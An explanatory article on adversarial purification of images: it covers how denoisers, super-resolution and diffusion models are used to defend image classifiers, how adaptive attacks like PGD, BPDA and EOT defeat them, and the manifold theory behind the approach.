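# Denoisers and super-resolution models as defences against adversarial images

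## What does it mean to clean an image before a classifier sees it?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes in pixel values and returns a label such as "turtle" or "rifle". The attacker uses optimisation to find the alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, by searching for the small change to the pixels that most disturbs the classifier's answer. To a person, the altered image often looks just like the original.

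Adversarial purification is a family of defences that restore every image and pass only the restored copy to the classifier. The model that restores the image, called a purifier, may be a denoiser, which recovers a picture from a noisy copy, or a super-resolution network, which produces a larger and more detailed picture from a small one. More recent purifiers are mostly diffusion models, which remove noise in a series of small steps and are also used in many image generators.

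### How small is a small change?

Researchers use a perturbation budget to limit how much an attacker may change an image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual one, the l-infinity budget, which caps the change to each pixel value. A common cap is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value in the image by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

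The l2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts in each colour value. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with an l2 budget of 1 can change one colour value from 0 to 1, or shift all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by about 0.018 each.

Real attackers need not respect either budget, and may make changes that people can see. Carlini and colleagues accept this but keep the budgets. A defence that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones, and stating a budget gives other people a specific claim to refute.

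### The defended system and its price

If f is the classifier and g is the purifier, the undefended system computes f(x) for an image x, and the defended one computes f(g(x)). In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) studied defences of this form with simple choices of g, such as JPEG compression, and gave the main argument for them. Defences built into the classifier tend to assume something about the attack, such as its perturbation budget or number of steps, which the attacker can change. A purifier that removes perturbations in general needs no such assumption.

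Cleaning the image also leaves the classifier f unchanged, which is useful to anyone who owns a large trained network and lacks the resources to retrain it. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) randomly replace some pixels with nearby ones and then smooth the result. Their purifier runs in front of an off-the-shelf classifier and has three settings to choose, and they used the same values against all six attacks they tried.

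The purifier g processes every image, although most are unattacked, so it can cause the classifier to mislabel images it would otherwise get right. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the system labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the same share for attacked images. Prakash and colleagues report 98.3% on clean images, but they kept only images that their classifier already labelled correctly, which were 76% of the original sample. On the whole sample, adding the purifier lowers clean accuracy by a little over one percentage point. They quote a loss of 8% for JPEG compression.

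### Who is attacking?

A robust accuracy means very little until one knows what the attacker knew. The literature has roughly three attackers.

A grey-box attacker has the classifier f, including its weights, but does not know about the purifier g. This attacker builds a perturbation against f alone and hopes that it survives g. Guo and colleagues used "grey-box" in this sense, and the purification paper *PurSAMERE* (2026) still does. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call this attacker a zero-knowledge adversary, and other papers use "oblivious".

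A black-box attacker has no access to the weights. The attacker can train a substitute network and attack that, since adversarial examples often transfer between networks, or send the system many images and watch its answers.

An adaptive white-box attacker knows both f and g and optimises through the pair, lacking only the outcome of the defence's random choices. Carlini and colleagues take this rule from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, under which a defender assumes that the enemy knows the design and keeps secret only what the defender can easily replace and the enemy cannot extract. Noise meets this standard if the purifier draws it afresh for each image, whereas an attacker can work out a single fixed pattern from the system's answers.

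How well a purifier protects a classifier can depend heavily on whether the attack takes account of the purifier. In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built a purifier that deletes random pixels and fills the gaps from the large-scale structure of the picture. They trained a classifier on images treated this way and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 91.3% against perturbations made on a separately trained ordinary network, but 40.8% when the attack took account of the purifier.

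Some papers from 2017 and 2018 used "white-box" for an attacker who could see the classifier but did not know that a defence existed. Prakash and colleagues did this, but a later table in the same paper calls attackers unaware of the defence "black-box". Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, concede in a footnote that their white-box attacks are really oblivious ones. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked both defences with full knowledge of them and reduced both to 0% accuracy at 4/255. They argue that security against an oblivious attacker has no practical use because any serious attacker will consider that a defence may be in place, which seems right. A grey-box test can show that a purifier fails, but passing one is only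 a minimum requirement.

### Attacking a toy purifier

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which owes its present role to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker starts from a random point inside the budget and computes the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction that raises the loss. Every pixel then moves a small distance α in its own direction, and the attacker clips any pixel that has left the budget back to the edge:

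x_new = clip( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

The attacker repeats this tens to thousands of times. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that no other method relying on gradients would do much better. But they tested ordinary classifiers, whose gradients are informative, and a purifier can make the gradients uninformative.

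Suppose a toy purifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels and then adds a little fresh noise. Guo and colleagues tested the rounding step as a defence, under the name bit-depth reduction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the levels are 0.143 apart. A pixel at 0.60 rounds to 0.571, and it still does after a shift of 8/255 (0.031) in either direction, so rounding completely erases the perturbation. But a pixel at 0.63, which would also round to 0.571, crosses the threshold at 0.643 when raised by 0.031 and rounds to 0.714 instead. Rounding has then made the attacker's change more than four times as large. If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, about 44% of them would be close enough to a threshold for a shift of 8/255 to push them across it.

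Plain PGD fails against a defence that rounds the image, even though adversarial examples still exist. Rounding has zero slope except at its jumps, where the slope is undefined. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is the gradient of the classifier f multiplied by the slope of the rounding step g, so it is also zero. PGD therefore never moves the image from its starting point, and a careless evaluator concludes that the defence is excellent. This is called gradient masking, because the gradient no longer leads to the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

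**Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** is their remedy for the rounding. On the forward pass the attacker runs the real purifier and gets the real loss. On the backward pass the attacker replaces the purifier with a smooth stand-in. For a purifier whose output resembles its input, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, g(x) = x, whose slope is 1:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the cleaned image g(x)

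Suppose that a brighter pixel raises the loss, and that each step is 2/255. The first step takes the pixel from 0.63 to 0.638, which doesn't change the classifier's input. The second takes it to 0.646, which crosses the threshold and changes the loss. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. BPDA uses the identity as a stand-in only on the backward pass. If the attacker used it on both passes, they would be attacking f alone, which is the grey-box attack again.

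BPDA works well only when the stand-in it uses to compute gradients closely resembles the purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how several purifiers change clean images. Blurring filters and JPEG stay close to the identity function, while diffusion purifiers alter the image far more, so BPDA with the identity as its stand-in is much weaker against them. Surviving this attack is therefore weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust.

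When the purifier has a usable gradient, computing it is better than approximating it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on web-shop pages, differentiates exactly through every call to the denoiser and uses the BPDA approximation only for JPEG. Differentiation can still go wrong when a purifier runs its own optimisation on each image. *TARO* (2026) points out that an attacker who treats the gradients inside that optimisation as constants drops a second-derivative term, so the attack no longer matches the defence.

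**Expectation over transformation (EOT)** deals with the noise. Once BPDA has restored a slope, the gradient still describes only one draw, that is, one run of the random purifier. A step that raises the loss for that draw may do nothing for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over n independent draws r₁ to rₙ at every step:

∇L(x) ≈ (1/n) · [ ∇L(x; r₁) + … + ∇L(x; rₙ) ]

Averaging an attack over random conditions began with physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) designed the surface of a 3D-printed turtle by averaging over viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. A standard classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Against a purifier, the attacker averages over draws of noise instead of camera angles.

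When a defence transforms the image at random, the attacker has to sample new transformations at each step of the attack. One of the ICLR defences randomly resized and padded the image. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of resizings, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied expectation over transformation (EOT) and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

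With all three tools in hand, one step of the attack on the toy purifier goes as follows.

1. Run the real purifier on the current image 20 times, with fresh noise each time.
2. Classify each of the 20 cleaned images and compute the gradient of the loss at each.
3. Pass these gradients back to the original pixels as if the purifier were the identity (BPDA), and average them (EOT).
4. Move each pixel by α in the direction of the average, then clip to the budget (PGD).

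*NADD* (2026), a paper on diffusion purifiers, runs the purifier 4,000 times to attack one small CIFAR-10 image, with 20 draws at each of 200 steps.

Averaging over draws made the attack on ME-Net much stronger. ME-Net's original evaluation had used BPDA without averaging. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated that attack on a faster variant of the purifier and measured a robust accuracy of 35%. Averaging over 40 draws at each step lowered it to 15%. A model with ME-Net's usual reconstruction method, which had produced the figures of 91.3% and 40.8%, fell to 13%.

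### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a particular attack failed to break. A better attack might break more, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if none of them breaks it gives a tighter bound. If one attack breaks three images out of ten and a second breaks three others, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but the true figure is at most 40%.

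Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list signs that a bound on a defence's accuracy is far too loose. A larger budget may fail to help the attacker, or a single-step attack may do better than one with many steps. A black-box attack may also beat a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker knows strictly more. They saw this last sign in a defence that recodes each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 80% accuracy against their own white-box attack, but perturbations carried over from another network reduced it to 67%. BPDA then reduced it to 30%.

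Even in careful recent tests, a stronger attack can still lower a purifier's measured accuracy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* reports that a longer attack, with one restart of a different kind, lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 percentage points on 20 pages, and another's by 2.5 points. With a budget of 128/255, half the pixel range, the two purifiers still kept 35% and 30% accuracy on ten pages. An attack with that budget should reduce accuracy nearly to chance, so unless chance is about a third on this task, a stronger attack probably exists.

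The main alternative to purification is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form, in which each training step runs PGD against the current network and trains the network to label the resulting images correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under attack, a claim that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not refute. However, in a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the method lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 79.4%.

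## Why should a restoration model undo an adversarial perturbation?

The usual reason for expecting purification to work is geometric. A 32-by-32 colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like television static. Photographs occupy a thin region of it, the natural-image manifold. A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a bent sheet of paper in a room. The argument has four premises:

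1. Natural images lie on the manifold or very near it.
2. An adversarial perturbation pushes an image off it.
3. A restoration model outputs points that lie on it.
4. The output lies close to the original image, and so has the original label.

If all four premises hold, the purifier undoes the attack. *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for super-resolution. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) describes the same reasoning as the foundation of diffusion purification, then disputes it. Each premise is partly true.

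### How thin is the region of natural images?

In *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2020) use a thought experiment to support the idea that natural images lie on a manifold. Slightly shifting, rotating, enlarging or brightening a photograph gives another natural-looking photograph, so a few kinds of change trace out a surface around each picture. Random pixel values almost never give a picture of anything.

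Researchers have also estimated the number of dimensions, d, of the region that images occupy, using the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. This works because the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, did this for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 colour values each at the usual size. Their estimates ran from 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours they used. As a check, they applied the method to pictures from an image generator with only ten free inputs, and got about ten. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) gives figures between about 21 and 59 for photographs of koalas and butterflies, depending on the estimator.

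These figures may be too low. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that a similar estimator, which uses each image's two nearest neighbours, underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it. A million images is enough for only two positions along each axis in 20 dimensions. A photograph's nearest neighbour is also usually a quite different photograph, much farther away than a perturbation of 8/255 could reach, whereas a purifier has to deal with the immediate surroundings of one picture.

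Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, measured the number of directions in which natural images vary around a given image. If noise of variance t is added to every pixel, and nearby natural images vary in only d directions, an ideal denoiser removes the noise in every other direction and leaves a squared error of t times d. Dividing the error by t therefore gives the local dimension. They applied this to 64-by-64 greyscale images, which have 4,096 pixels. Pictures of small objects on blank backgrounds had a low local dimension, whereas pictures full of dense texture had a nearly full one. Both kinds occurred at noise variances from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻², a range that includes the scale of an 8/255 perturbation (a variance of about 10⁻³). A densely textured picture may therefore have hardly any directions in which a small perturbation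 leaves the manifold.

Guth and colleagues also estimate that natural images fill a fraction of about 10^(−1.14n) of the space, where n is the number of pixels. Such a small volume does not imply few dimensions, because a box that spans about 7% of the range along every axis has the same volume and extends in every direction. A pixel that can move by 8/255 either way covers about 6% of its range, so all of an attacker's changes could fit inside such a box. Natural images are therefore rare, but the premise that they form a surface with few dimensions holds much better for some pictures than for others.

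### Which way does an attack push?

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) studied the direction of adversarial perturbations on images whose manifold they knew exactly. They made the images by taking the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and using a formula to shift, shear, scale and rotate them at random. For any point in pixel space, they could then search for the nearest image that the formula could have produced.

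When PGD was run on 1,000 test images, the nearest legitimate image to an adversarial example was almost always the original, and the distance back to it was almost the full length of the perturbation. The perturbations therefore pointed away from the manifold of legitimate images at nearly right angles. The same was true of handwritten characters, although there the manifold had to be approximated from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

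This is good evidence about the direction of the perturbation, but weaker evidence that projection restores the label. Stutz and colleagues fixed the font and class at their true values when searching for the nearest letter, so the search could not have returned the wrong letter. Their attacker could also change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, nearly ten times 8/255. The images were characters on blank backgrounds, the kind of picture for which the manifold idea works best.

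Salvatore and colleagues offer an explanation for why attacks leave the manifold. They started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural images of one class varied in about 20. The region the classifier labels "cat" therefore extends in almost every direction, and most routes into it from a picture of a dog lead off the manifold.

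Their theory predicts that networks with lower-dimensional class regions should be more robust, and they found this pattern across 18 networks. In their toy case, the class region is an ellipsoid. As its dimension rises to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50. But for an image with 3,072 values, the longest perturbation allowed by a budget of 8/255 per value has a squared length of only about 3. The toy case therefore explains why higher dimension brings the wrong class closer, but not why the wrong class is close enough for such a small perturbation to reach.

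### What an ideal denoiser computes

For denoisers, there is an exact formula for what the best possible restorer returns. Let x be a clean image and

y = x + σz

its noisy copy, where z is standard Gaussian noise, independent in each pixel, and σ sets its strength. The denoiser sees only y and tries to make the squared error of its estimate as small as possible on average. The best estimate is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced y, with each one weighted by its probability given y. This mean, written E[x|y], satisfies

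E[x|y] = y + σ² ∇log p_σ(y)

Here p_σ is the probability density of noisy images, obtained by blurring the density p of clean images with a Gaussian. The gradient ∇log p_σ(y), known as the score, points in the direction in which p_σ rises fastest. The best denoiser therefore moves the image towards more probable images, by an amount that depends on the noise.

Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli give a short proof. If g is the density of the noise, then

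p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) g(y − x) dx

The gradient of the Gaussian g(y − x) with respect to y is (x − y)/σ² times g(y − x) itself. Differentiating under the integral therefore gives

∇p_σ(y) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − y) p(x) g(y − x) dx

Dividing both sides by p_σ(y) turns p(x) g(y − x) into the probability of x given y, so the right-hand side becomes (E[x|y] − y)/σ². The left-hand side becomes ∇log p_σ(y). Rearranging gives the formula.

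According to *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024), Herbert Robbins published the idea in 1956 and credited it to Maurice Tweedie, and Koichi Miyasawa published it independently in 1961. It is usually called Tweedie's formula.

In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) proved a version of this result for denoising autoencoders, neural networks that encode a noisy copy of an input and reconstruct the clean input from the code. As the noise shrinks to zero, the best reconstruction approaches x + σ²∇log p(x), where p is the density of the clean data rather than the blurred data. They also explained that the network must distinguish neighbouring images on the manifold to reconstruct them, so it stays sensitive to changes along the manifold. It can ignore changes across the manifold, where there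 are no other clean images to distinguish.

### A line in the plane

Suppose an image has two pixels. In natural images, the first pixel follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second is always 0, so all natural images lie on the horizontal axis of the plane. Let σ = 0.5, so σ² = 0.25.

With the noise added, the first pixel has variance 1.25 and the second 0.25. For a Gaussian with mean 0, the score is minus the value divided by the variance, so at a noisy point (a, b) it is (−a/1.25, −b/0.25). Multiplying by σ² gives (−0.2a, −b), and adding this to (a, b) gives the estimate (0.8a, 0).

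The clean point (1, 0) maps to (0.8, 0). If an attacker moves it to (1.2, 0.3), the denoiser returns (0.96, 0). The denoiser removes any shift off the line that forms the manifold, so the 0.3 becomes 0, and it keeps 80% of any shift along the line, so the 0.2 becomes 0.16.

Suppose a classifier labels a point a cat if a + 2b is below 1.5 and a dog otherwise, and that 1.5 is the true boundary on the line. The weight of 2 on the second pixel is arbitrary, because every natural image has b = 0 and any weight would have fitted the training data equally well. The attacked point scores 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, so the undefended classifier mistakes the cat for a dog. If the denoiser is applied first, the score is 0.96 and the classifier correctly labels the point a cat.

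The defence also makes the attacker's job much harder. Without the denoiser, a well-aimed shift of length 0.22 is enough to make the classifier label the cat at (1, 0) a dog. With it, the attacker has to push the first pixel to 1.875, a shift of 0.875, which makes the image a genuine dog. However, the denoiser also shrinks genuine dogs between 1.5 and 1.875 to scores below 1.5, so the defended system labels them cats. These dogs make up about 3.6% of all natural images in the example, and they are misclassified even without an attack.

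The same calculation works for Gaussian data in any number of dimensions. The denoiser keeps a share v/(v + σ²) of any shift along a direction in which the data have variance v. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that components along directions with no variance therefore go to zero at once. Real images, however, probably vary a little in most directions. If the line had a thickness with standard deviation 0.1, the denoiser would let through about 4% of an off-line shift at σ = 0.5, but half of it at σ = 0.1. Stronger denoising removes more of the attack but also more of the picture. At σ = 2, the denoiser keeps only 20% of the position along the line.

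### Does the output land on the manifold?

In the line example, the denoiser's output always lies on the manifold, because an average of points on a straight line is also on the line. If the manifold is curved or broken, the output may lie off it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the estimate as an average over all plausible clean signals, and *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (Permenter and Yuan, 2023) points out that this average can fall anywhere in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the data points. If the only two natural images were the numbers −1 and 1, equally common, an ideal denoiser with σ = 0.5 would turn an input of 0.1 into 0.38, which is neither image. With photographs, averaging several plausible sharp pictures produces a blurred one.

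Even so, denoising often comes close to projection, which moves a point to the nearest place on the manifold. *Representation Learning* (2012) had already described this as what an autoencoder's reconstruction should do. Most random noise must point off the manifold, since almost all directions do. Permenter and Yuan showed that, when the noise is small, projecting a noisy image onto a manifold of d dimensions in a space of n brings it back near the original, with a remaining error at most of the order of √(d/n) times the distance the image moves. With the highest of the ImageNet estimates by Pope and colleagues, d = 43, and n = 150,528, that factor is about 1.7%.

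A diffusion model avoids the averaging problem by taking many small steps at decreasing noise levels. Permenter and Yuan show that a common form of this procedure approximates gradient descent on the squared distance to the manifold. So the premise that the output lies on the manifold is more plausible for a diffusion purifier than for a denoiser that runs once.

Moving a perturbed image to the nearest natural image may not restore its label, since that natural image could belong to another class. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) is encouraging because it reports that common datasets fall into separate pieces of different dimensions, and that an image's class label is a good guide to which piece it belongs to. Guth and colleagues, however, found that a path of highly probable images connects any two images by fading the first to plain grey and then raising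 the contrast of the second. But that path is far longer than a budget of 8/255 allows, so the finding does little to weaken the argument.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

A perfect projector leaves unchanged any image that is already on the manifold. If a classifier misclassifies some of these images, an attacker who finds them can get past any purifier that works by projection.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as "Adversarial Spheres", showed that such mistakes can exist even when ordinary testing finds none. Their data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task was to tell which sphere a point was on. They trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more without seeing an error. They then ran PGD, but moved the point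 back onto its own sphere after each step, so that every candidate was a legitimate data point with an unchanged true label.

The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved a bound for this dataset. If a model mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error is at most about

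Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. In high dimensions almost all of a sphere lies close to any equator one draws on it, so even a small patch of errors is near almost everything. The bound applies to every model, however its designers built or trained it.

The best reply is that spheres are a poor model of photographs. A sphere in 500 dimensions is a surface of 499 dimensions, so only one direction leads off it at any point. If the dimension were 40, close to the estimates for ImageNet, the same 1% error rate would allow an average distance to the nearest error of 0.37, over a third of the radius. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors with their attack when they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions. This reply is weaker for densely textured pictures, because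 the set of photographs has many more dimensions near them.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a classifier for the same spheres that makes almost no errors, even under attack, so the task doesn't make vulnerability inevitable. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) observes that theorems of this type assume each class spreads smoothly over its space, so they don't apply when the data occupy a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. The paper adds that such concentration doesn't guarantee robustness.

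Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold examples in more realistic images. For each class, they trained a generative model that turns a short code into an image, and let the attacker change the code instead of the pixels. The results were recognisable edits, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and usually changed the pixels more.

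On-manifold adversarial examples became rarer as the classifier trained on more images and made fewer ordinary mistakes, though the link was less clear for pictures of clothing. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often regardless of how much data the classifier trained on. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes a classifier makes on new data.

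In the line example, the defended system also mislabels dogs between 1.5 and 1.875 even without an attack, so an attacker can move a dog at 1.9 into that range by shifting it 0.03. Training the classifier better, or using a purifier that alters images less, would shrink the range. A purifier is not expected to correct errors on natural images, but it may well create some.

### A chosen perturbation is not random noise

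The result of Permenter and Yuan depends on the noise being random. Random noise does not favour the few directions along the manifold, but an attacker has reason to. In the plane, the shift to (1.2, 0.3) has a length of 0.36, which denoising reduces to 0.16. If an attacker makes a shift of the same length entirely along the line, 0.29 remains.

A trained network also has a weakness that the ideal denoiser lacks. It is trained only on natural images with random noise, so training does not constrain its behaviour on the unusual inputs that an attacker may construct. Guth and colleagues show this with artificial data in 1,000 dimensions, drawn from two Gaussians of different widths. A network trained to denoise at a single noise level estimated the score accurately where the data lay and badly elsewhere.

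Defenders can reply that ordinary attacks resemble random noise in the way they move an image off the manifold. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, the perturbations left the manifold almost at right angles, and denoisers are good at correcting that kind of displacement. But those attacks targeted a classifier with no purifier in front of it, so the attacker had no reason to avoid directions that a purifier would erase. This argument therefore applies only to a grey-box attacker.

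A better approach is to train the network at many noise levels and add fresh noise before denoising, as diffusion purifiers do. The network's input then looks more like the images it trained on. In the artificial example, Guth and colleagues recovered the correct density by training across noise levels with an extra objective that kept the levels consistent. But the added noise does not cancel the attacker's shift, and any part of the shift that lies along the manifold may remain after denoising.

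### The restorer has gradients of its own

An adaptive white-box attacker can differentiate through the purifier, and the gradient shows which changes will survive purification. In the line example, the slope of the denoiser is 0.8 along the line and 0 across it, so PGD on the whole system immediately stops using its perturbation budget on the second pixel.

With an ideal purifier this would do the attacker only limited good. The gradient leads along the manifold, where the attacker has to find a real generalisation error or change what the picture shows. For a diffusion purifier with an exact score, Kassis and colleagues quote a formula for the probability of returning a clean image x̂ from an input x:

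P(x̂ | x) ∝ p(x̂) · exp(−‖x̂ − x‖² / 2s²)

The first factor is larger for natural images, and the second is larger for images close to the input, where s grows as the purifier adds more noise. An output that isn't a natural image is very unlikely, whatever the attacker does to x.

Kassis and colleagues object that the score comes from a neural network, which can itself be attacked. They prove that backpropagating the classifier's loss through the purifier optimises the entire sequence of denoising steps, so the attack steers the purifier towards outputs that the classifier misclassifies. They take this to refute the claim that the purifier projects images onto the manifold.

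The theorem shows only that the attacker can influence each step, which is also true of the ideal denoiser in the plane. The network's weights stay fixed throughout the attack, and the proof describes how their effect depends on the input. How far the outputs stray from natural images depends on the errors in the learned score, which only experiments can measure. But the objection does defeat any argument that a purifier is safe because it projects by design. The design guarantees projection only if the learned score is correct at the inputs the attacker chooses, and the attacker looks for inputs where it is wrong.

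### Why super-resolution needs a different argument

A super-resolution network trains on large photographs paired with smaller copies of them. Mustafa and colleagues used EDSR, one such network already trained on high-resolution photographs, and did not train it further. This makes the defence easy to adopt, but it also means that the network had never had to remove an adversarial perturbation, or noise of any kind, from its input.

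Tweedie's formula doesn't explain why a super-resolution model should undo an adversarial perturbation. Gaussian noise can turn any clean image into any noisy one, so the best denoised estimate is defined for every input. Shrinking a photograph adds no noise, so the small images used to train a super-resolution model all lie on a thin manifold, and the training objective doesn't determine what the model should do with inputs off that manifold.

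Suppose a network is trained to return points in the plane unchanged, and every training point lies on the horizontal axis. A network that maps (a, b) to (a, 0) would fit this data perfectly, and so would one that maps (a, b) to (a, 5b). If an attack moves a point vertically off the axis, the first network removes the shift and the second makes it five times larger.

If anything, super-resolution should preserve the perturbation. Shrinking a faithful enlargement should give back the small image it was made from. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli built this requirement into their super-resolution method, which uses a denoiser to fill in the missing detail. Given an attacked image, a method that meets the requirement exactly would reproduce the whole perturbation in the shrunken copy.

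Mustafa and colleagues also use the manifold explanation, and they test it by comparing the features that a classifier extracts from clean, attacked and restored images. But they describe a different mechanism. Adversarial perturbations consist mostly of high-frequency patterns, and EDSR adds high-frequency detail to the image. Mustafa and colleagues suggest that this new detail smooths out the image's frequency spectrum and destroys the pattern that fooled the classifier. They also apply a wavelet filter before EDSR to remove some of the pattern directly.

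A restoration model may defend a classifier by disrupting the perturbation. An adversarial perturbation is a precise pattern fitted to one classifier, and adding detail or changing the scale may spoil that fit even if the image moves no closer to the manifold of natural images. This could work well against a grey-box attacker. But an adaptive attacker can fit a new pattern to the enlarged image, and disruption alone gives no reason to expect that to fail.

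## How did the first learned denoisers work, and why did they fail?

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) were the first to try a learned denoiser as a defence, and the same experiment showed how to defeat it. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. Their attack made four small classifiers mislabel almost every digit. Blurring the images lowered one convolutional network's error on attacked digits from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%.

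They then trained an autoencoder to compress the 784 pixels of a digit into 128 numbers and rebuild the picture from them. They trained it to turn attacked digits back into the originals and leave clean digits unchanged. Putting the autoencoder in front of the convolutional network reduced the network's error on attacked digits to 2.6%. An autoencoder trained on attacks against one classifier also protected the others, with an error of at most 9.2% in any pairing. Even an autoencoder trained only to remove weak Gaussian noise kept errors between 5% and 12%.

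Gu and Rigazio next attacked the autoencoder and classifier together as a single, longer network. The attack succeeded with perturbations that were, by their measure of average distortion, 41% to 60% smaller than those that had fooled the classifiers alone, so adding the autoencoder had made the system easier to attack. They suggested that the autoencoder had blind spots of its own because it had learned nothing about the classification task. They also noted that an attacker can pass gradients back through any such preprocessing step.

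They responded by dropping the purifier and training the classifier with a penalty that makes each layer less sensitive to its input. This raised the distortion an attacker needed by only 8% to 27%. Other researchers kept the purifier and tried to prevent the attacker from using its gradient.

### MagNet and secret weights

*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) combines a detector, which rejects images far from the manifold of natural images, with a reformer, which moves the remaining images towards it. Both use autoencoders trained only on clean images. Such an autoencoder should reproduce natural images well and other images badly, so one kind of detector rejects any image that the autoencoder changes too much. Another kind compares the classifier's output before and after the image passes through the autoencoder. The reformer sends the autoencoder's output to the classifier.

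On MNIST, MagNet kept more than 99% accuracy against nine of ten attacks when the attacker did not know its weights. Meng conceded that an attacker who had the weights could always fool the reformer, and proposed training many autoencoders and choosing one at random for each session or image. An extra term in the training loss pushed the autoencoders to differ. This defence assumes that the attacker knows how it works but not its weights, which Meng calls a graybox attack, though that is not the usual sense of the term. Accuracy against a strong attack was 0% when the attacker knew the weights and 80% when they were secret.

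The secrecy gave little protection against a stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for a perturbation that fooled all of them at once. Their attack looks for the smallest perturbation, measured in l2 norm, that makes the classifier return a chosen wrong label without triggering the detectors, with no fixed limit on its size.

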